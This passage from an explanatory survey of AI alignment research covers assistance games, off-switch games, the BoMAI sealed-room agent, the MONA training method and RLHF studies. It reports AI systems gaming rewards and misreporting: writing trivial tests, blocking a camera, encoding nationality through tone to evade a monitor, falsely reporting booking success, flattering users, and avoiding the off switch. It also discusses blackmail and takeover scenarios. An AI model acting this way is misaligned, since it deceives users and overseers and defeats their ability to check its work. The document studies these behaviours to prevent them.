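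This depends on the human picking whichever machine looks better at the time. An optimal human could make the false display unnecessary by using the choice between two CPU machines as a code, in which picking the first means "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible unless the two sides have agreed on the code. Letting the human state the preference is a more natural remedy. Messages from the assistant alone don't help, because only the human knows the preference. The assistant could ask, but the paper focuses on assistants that make so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

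Here the human is misled, since they think they have chosen a GPU machine. The calculation also leaves out how people feel about being tricked. If the human minded the trick by more than 4.5 points, the accurate display would be better.

An assistant can learn from human behaviour without any trick if it knows that the human is trying to teach it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot can see everything except which shape the person wants. At one point, the only good move for the first shape is to place a block at the side, while the second shape allows a block at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is thinking only about building learns little from seeing a block placed at the side. If it was 30% confident in the first shape, it becomes only 46% confident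 and builds the second. No move by the person can prevent this. A robot that expects people to choose moves partly to signal their goal can identify that goal after one move.

### A summary for someone who makes mistakes

Interference can help even when both sides know the same things. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual with the exact values or a short summary that shows only which setting is better. With the summary, the right setting is worth 4 on average.

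The human is Boltzmann-rational, like the one in the RLHF model. With β = 1, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the options differ by 1 point, 98.2% when they differ by 4 and 99.9% when they differ by 7. They therefore average 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. An optimal human would do equally well with either.

The summary's advantage is small, at most about 2% for any value of β, and it reverses for people who choose almost at random. With β = 0.1, the payoff is 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because such people benefit from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include length. The summary helps only because it keeps the human from learning that the choice hardly matters.

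### How much to hide

An experiment in the paper measures the loss from hiding options when the human also has private knowledge. A human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number, and the assistant sees the second for some or all of the products. The assistant can hide products so that the human can't choose them. Its best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, but it may then hide the one the human would rightly have preferred.

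In 30,000 simulated trials per setting, hiding never helped an assistant that had seen none of the numbers. Assistants that had seen more did better by hiding more, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one, so it was in effect choosing for the human. The table gives exact averages for three extreme cases of the same game.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing, human picks the best visible product | Assistant sees all its numbers, human picks the best visible product | Assistant sees all its numbers, human picks at random |
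|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell a careful human its five numbers, the two would earn 1.48 on average, more than they would with any amount of hiding.

Emmons and colleagues did not run tests with people, and their theorems mostly describe optimal pairs of policies, which are extremely hard to compute in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a simpler repeated game. These methods guarantee about 63% of the best pair's reward in the long run.

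### Acting without asking

Private knowledge can also lead a well-meaning assistant to avoid its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, the robot loses nothing by always waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows as much as the AI.

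In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
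| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Waiting then signals that the code is modern, so the human blocks it on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.75 points.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, an assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the whole number, the optimal assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which allowing one extra message changes an assistant that always waits into one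 that almost never does. But if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always wait without reducing the payoff.

These results assume a single round, a payoff that both sides share and no penalty for consulting the human. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoff may omit something the human cares about, so an assistant that bypasses the off switch to maximise that payoff could do harm.

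Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that an assistant may keep quiet about a danger because it expects the human to ignore the warning. For example, a warehouse robot has detected that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's planned grasp is dangerous. A safe grasp is worth 430 points and a dangerous one −840, so the plan looks to the operator to be worth 49 points on average. Asking for approval loses 100 points, and if the operator treats the question as routine, they will approve the plan anyway. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably falls.

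If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, an operator who cares about the damage will stop it. Asking then scores 96 points more on average than never asking, even if only half of operators would want to stop the grasp. Tong also shows that repeated accidents can eventually make the operator suspicious enough to intervene. The robot in this model can only ask or act, but a real one might be able to report the broken bracket.

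### The price of punishing every omission

A person who sets an agent's reward can't assume that the agent shares their goal. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's owner finds that the agent has been leaving invoices off the monthly list of bills to approve. The missing invoices may be duplicates that the owner would have paid twice, or bills that expose the agent's mistakes. The omission fits both explanations, so the owner has to look at the invoices before lowering the agent's reward.

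Penalising every omission would discourage the useful filtering as well as the cover-up. In the CUDA list example, a penalty large enough to stop the assistant from removing versions would cut the human's success rate from 100% to 53%. The monitor that Li and colleagues trained would have the same problem if it flagged every omission from a list as deception.

The results on communication suggest a less restrictive rule. The owner could let the agent shorten the list as long as it reports what it removed and why, and keeps the full list available. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. A helpful agent would lose little under this rule, though the owner would have to spend time reading the reports. If an agent left an invoice out of both the list and the report, the owner could no longer excuse it for having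 no other way to share what it knew. But the owner would still have to compare the report with the original invoices, because an agent that wanted to hide a mistake could call a genuine bill a duplicate.

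## Agents rewarded only for the current episode or step

A *myopic* agent counts only the reward of the current episode or step when it chooses an action. A bookkeeping agent that also counted June's reward might leave an invoice off May's list because the invoice would expose a mistake and lower that later reward. A myopic agent would have no such reason to hide the invoice. Two designs use myopia to remove the incentive for long hidden plans while a person still sets the reward. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical agent that works in a sealed room and counts the reward of one session at a time. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method, which researchers have tried on language models, that scores each step by what an overseer expects it to be worth.

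### A door that opens too late

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door unlocks, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

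Suppose an episode has 20 steps and honest work earns 0.7 points a step. After step 12, the agent could persuade the operator to leave and start a takeover on its behalf. It would lose the reward for the remaining 8 steps, which is 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 points, and even a successful takeover would come too late to raise its reward for the episode. This setup is the sealed room that Cohen mentioned as a way to make one of his six assumptions false.

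In the paper's design for the room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and more concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, though Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

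### Learning from a mentor

Like AIXI, BoMAI treats programs as hypotheses about the world. But instead of planning with all the programs that still fit, it picks the single most probable one at the start of each episode and chooses the policy that maximises

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ,

the total reward that this program predicts for the episode's m steps.

BoMAI plans as if its leading model were certainly true, which makes it less inclined to experiment. In the earlier example, an agent with enough rounds left had reason to test even an improbable proximal model of reward, but BoMAI would never run that test.

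It still has to learn, and for this it relies on a second person, the *mentor*, who chooses every action in some episodes. BoMAI hands over episode i with probability

pᵢ = min(1, η · IGᵢ),

where IGᵢ is how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The *limited exploration* theorem shows that the sum of all the pᵢ² has a finite expected value, C. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each handover is expected to remove some of it.

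The mentor therefore handles, on average, at most √(Cn) of the first n episodes. If C were 100, that would be at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes and 10,000 of the first million. But C may be astronomically large, because the proof obtains its upper limit on C by dividing by the starting weights of the true world and the true mentor, and any program that describes a world with people in it starts with a minute weight. The mentor's share of episodes eventually falls towards zero, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

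Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get. They suspect that BoMAI would far outperform the mentor, because no person learns everything they could from what they observe. Both proofs assume that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true world and the true mentor. Meeting that condition would require simulating the entire world and many alternatives, so nobody can run BoMAI.

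### Why the room is not enough

An agent that knew its rewards were final before the door opened would have no reason to seek power outside the room. But BoMAI has to learn this from experience. Because the computer stores each reward in memory, BoMAI might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. It could then trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. This belief is a version of Cohen's proximal model, so ordinary experience cannot rule it out.

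BoMAI's starting weights are designed to favour the safer model, in which the reward is whatever the operator types. Each program has ℓ cells of working memory for computing what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory for what happens between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program whose predicted rewards depend on events outside the room must track both those events and the room, which should take more cells. If β is 1/2 and the outside events take 50 extra cells, the dangerous model starts with about a quadrillionth of the safer one's weight.

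The paper calls a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the same episode. The safety theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1.

The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter looked for evidence in ten tasks from a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs. Programs for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks, from about 20 units or fewer in the smallest tasks to 1,600 in one of the largest. They offered this only to show that researchers can test the assumption. The evidence is weak because a network can choose good moves in a game without containing a model of the game.

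Lowering β penalizes memory more harshly, which also reduces the true model's starting weight, because that model needs enough memory to describe a room with a person in it. The lower weight raises the limit on C, and with it the number of episodes the mentor may have to handle.

The theorem covers only the long run. For the early period, the paper argues informally that the mentor can soon teach BoMAI that opening the door ends its reward, well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, also makes only informal claims about this period.

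### Inside the room

BoMAI's safety theorem does not guarantee that its answers are true. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing one, and being correct increases its reward only to the extent that the operator can recognise correctness. Hutter had long expected capable agents to manipulate their teachers, and the sealed room does not prevent this.

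Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think people can fix this kind of deception by trial and error, because it does not lead to a takeover. They suggest that after discovering a faulty answer, a better-informed team asks for a new proposal and then, in a separate episode, for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Myopia helps because the agent gains nothing in the later episode by defending its earlier proposal. But it is again rewarded for being convincing, so it might talk the team out of a good proposal.

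They find blackmail more worrying. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator types a high reward, and since it doesn't care about that world, it would have no reason to call the threat off. They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside. That would work, but an operator who came for advice couldn't use any of it.

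Under the theorem, BoMAI has no reason to aim for effects outside the room, but the theorem does not limit those effects. An operator who enters a reward of 1 for a persuasive but flawed drug design may leave the room and have the drug made. Trial and error solves this problem only if someone discovers the flaw before it does serious harm.

### Hugh and Arthur

A sealed room also rules out most jobs. A bookkeeping agent, for example, has to write to suppliers and pay bills while it works. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed a way to limit an agent's planning without isolating it, which he called *approval-directed* behaviour. In his example, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

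Hugh does not have to rate every action, because Arthur predicts the ratings. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and hours to think. Christiano argued that Arthur and AIXI would both learn that the rating is whatever Hugh types in, but that Arthur, unlike AIXI, would not try to manipulate what Hugh types, because he does not choose actions for their effect on later ratings. If Hugh were careless, Christiano expected Arthur to do sloppy work rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

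The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so whichever of them has worse judgment limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and drives across. If Hugh would instead rate a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

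Christiano's biggest concerns included whether such an agent would be useful without an extremely powerful overseer and whether developers could make it intelligent without creating goals inside it. His later proposal, in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, starts from a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning.

### Scoring a step by its expected value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method in *MONA* and tested it at Google DeepMind. One of these researchers wrote, in a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post of the same name, that the idea came from Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, who co-authored the work on decoupled approval.

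Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through at least two steps that work only together. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

up to the end of the episode. MONA trains it to maximise only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's *approval*, a forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

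Suppose the bookkeeping agent first writes the checklist that the owner will use to judge the month, and then does the books. The numbers in the table are invented, and γ = 1. The checklist's score includes the owner's forecast of how useful it will be.

| Checklist | Score for the checklist | Later score for the books | Ordinary training maximises | MONA maximises at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
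| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **0.8** |
| Easy to pass | 0.5 | 1.0 | **1.5** | 0.5 |

Both methods use the same scores, but ordinary training favours the easy checklist because it makes the second score easier to earn. MONA favours the thorough checklist without requiring the owner to detect the scheme.

Farquhar and colleagues show this with causal influence diagrams. In the diagram for ordinary training, arrows lead from the present action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, so it still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its present action.

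### Tests that are too easy

The first experiment closely resembles the checklist example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

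After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent's measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on good tests that it had not been shown.

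The scoring model gave no credit for coverage, so MONA did not directly reward the agent for writing varied tests. It removed the incentive to write trivial ones, and the agent presumably wrote varied tests because of its existing habits. An agent that already preferred trivial tests might have kept writing them.

### Nationality in the tone of a summary

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the made-up data, the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, while cash flow predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

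The ordinary agent exceeded that limit in five runs while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It summarised one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when the same application called her English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

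The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide nationality. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone.

They also tested whether the trick needed both steps. Early in training, the slanted summaries worked nearly as well on an untrained decision-maker as on the agent itself. Later, the agent developed something like a private code, becoming better at reading its own summaries while the untrained decision-maker got less out of them.

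### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera.

Here Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without tampering. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer would not normally know how many steps a hidden trick takes.

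The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks. Using their released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training ended with tampering in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. MONA also corrected an agent that began training with a policy of always blocking the camera, so it does more than prevent agents from discovering how to tamper.

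A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but did not stick to it, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Forecasts instead of results

A developer might want to improve the overseer's forecast by checking what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers had an untrained copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would respond to nationality, even though no reward from later steps was passed back to it.

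Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce this approval. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans they could carry out. Usually they would judge how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. They could also use a prediction market, but traders might notice that a summary reveals nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, which would lead the overseers to approve the trick. At the other extreme, overseers play out the whole episode and score the step by its actual result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

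This rule conflicts with some of the earlier proposals. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from consequences, and Byrnes would wait a year before pressing the button. In Holmström's model, a free signal that carries extra information about effort is always worth using. MONA excludes such signals from the reward because the agent can act to make them look good. If the tax office sends a letter a year later about an error in the books, the owner can use it to judge future proposals better, but not to score the step that caused the error.

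### One step can be enough

MONA does not discourage an agent from misleading the overseer with a single action. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs made this a poor strategy, but MONA itself did not discourage it. If a bookkeeping agent can post $400 to "miscellaneous expenses" in one step, with an explanation the owner believes, it has the same incentive to do so under MONA as under ordinary training.

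Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because a single step is usually easier to judge and does less damage than a long plan. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This works well when steps are small and ordinary, but it does not help when the agent knows something about a step that the overseer cannot discover, as in the copied essay.

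Short horizons also don't guarantee that an agent will avoid long reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points and one looking two steps ahead loses 91. A myopic agent could similarly stumble into a long reward hack if every step towards it happened to look good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding one by deliberate search.

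A trained agent may also care about something other than its reward. The researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training might not produce myopic agents. An agent with long-term goals of its own could use one approved step to commit its later selves to those goals. MONA gives it no reward for doing so, but training might still favour agents with such goals if they are good at the task.

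### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA's performance depends on how well the overseer forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would collect by taking over after the step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If approval equals what a perfect player would collect, the agent plays perfectly, which includes using any loophole in the reward. In the camera task, the researchers avoided this by computing approval from a player that did the task as intended. A real overseer could do that only if they already knew how to do the task.

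MONA's developers acknowledge that the method would probably miss plans like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer at their level would have given it low approval. MONA therefore gives up brilliant strategies that nobody understands along with harmful ones. In early 2025 its developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because people could still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating. They expected it to become useful when monitoring was no longer enough.

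A reader of the blog post asked whether the agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah replied that if the agent were booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book". He therefore expected the agent to be inefficient but not useless. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions. One of the researchers answered that in the loan task the agent's true score rose during training, although its overseer was the same model as the untrained agent. But part of the reward in that task was based on the correct loan decisions, which an ordinary overseer may not know.

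Heath tested what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether a move in the camera task would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never tampered but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval was exact.

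These were small pilot runs, mostly with a single random seed, and none lasted more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the tampering back. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of tampering may show only that the classifiers were too weak to train the agent. The original team has moved on to other work, so others will have to test MONA on tasks that weren't designed to invite cheating.

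## Experiments in which human raters were misled

The overseers in the MONA experiments were programs and other models. In other studies, people judged the work, and several companies have trained assistants on real users' reactions. Training often raised people's ratings without improving the work. Better evidence may help if raters could not see what the agent had done, but it is unlikely to change their ratings if they saw the agent's actions and liked them.

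### A hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. People needed to give feedback on less than 1% of what an agent did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make, while the robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours.

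OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes the failure mentioned earlier, in which a simulated hand seemed to grasp an object but was only between it and the camera. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

This harm came entirely from what the raters could not see. They wanted a grasp, and a second camera at the side would have exposed the trick. The problem was easy to fix because someone had noticed it and knew which cue was missing. The MONA agents that blocked a camera with a box in 2025 used a similar trick, though a program rather than a person monitored them.

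### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes language models better at their tasks or only better at convincing people. Lang and colleagues call it the work closest to their theory of feedback from partial observations.

In the first task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but reading all of it at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. The 35 raters for the first task were experienced readers, and the 10 for the second were students who knew Python.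 Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

People judged the models before and after training but did not supply the reward during training, because that would have cost too much. For the questions, two reward models supplied it instead. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

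| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of similar judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, model of Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions. In the first, raters were wrong more than half the time. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

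Before training, the models often defended a wrong answer badly, for example by arguing for one choice and then switching to the other. Afterwards they argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The faulty programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, which the programs passed. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried.

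When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, correctness rose and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, made the models misleading. They also tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching faulty programs from a model with planted misbehaviour, but it did little better than chance on these models.

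Raters in this study could in principle have found every error. They missed some partly because they ran out of time, and partly because they then relied on signs of quality that the models had learned to produce.

### A reward model that had not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models were not given the story during training. The model answering the questions was given only the opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not indicate whether its answers were correct.

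Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before it answered. When both models had the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the story was cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so this rerun did not reproduce the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with people.

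They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues write that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

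It is undisputed that real raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but there is disagreement about whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models. A reward model that isn't given the story can reward arguments only for sounding right, so the question-answering results show what happens when the source of reward lacks the evidence. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer supplied it. The programming results are better evidence about ordinary training, because the reward came from running the code on two simple tests, which is about as much as many busy reviewers would try.

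### Two users in a hundred

Carroll had already helped lead a study of assistants trained on ratings from their users instead of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the model on them and repeated the process.

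In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful wish, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the assistant highly if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. Showing users the error would remove the first harm but not the second, because users in the second setting had already seen the whole answer and liked it.

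Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in their experiment susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognize them from details in their conversations and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else ordinary, sensible advice. Training favors this because encouraging the 2% does not reduce the reward the assistant gets from the other 98%.

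Behavior that targets a small group of users is also hard to detect. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

The researchers tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

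A shorter horizon would not have prevented the encouragement either, because those conversations consisted of a single reply and a myopic agent would have had the same incentive. Williams and colleagues found similar harms when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these results come from simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people give them.

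### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Users of Meta's assistant can react to a message with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict hearts, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

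The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that ignored them, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The assistant became bubblier, and when training pushed too hard for hearts, it began ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to get one. Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, even proper ones, and the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Nothing was hidden from anyone in this case, but users gave hearts for what they liked, which was often the tone.

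On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account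 reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings-based reward from the effects of the other changes.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence, because the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Under Holmström's theorem, the testers' unease was the kind of second signal worth using.

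OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which can reflect consequences that users can't judge when they first read an answer. For example, someone praised for a bad plan won't yet know what harm the plan will do. Still, the immediate cause of the sycophancy was that people liked agreeable answers.

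Similar training has continued with newer models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. The agent found two ways to avoid bad ratings. The first was to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the developers initially discarded any example containing such a command. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

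Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalised for code it had not written. It edited less and less often until the developers noticed and changed the reward. In both cases, the problem was how the company turned users' reactions into reward. Users had not been fooled, and they did not particularly like broken commands or needless questions.

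Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get something done will complain. This is reasonable for faults that people notice, but users whose bookings had silently failed would probably not have known to complain until they reached the airport.

### People checking an agent's work

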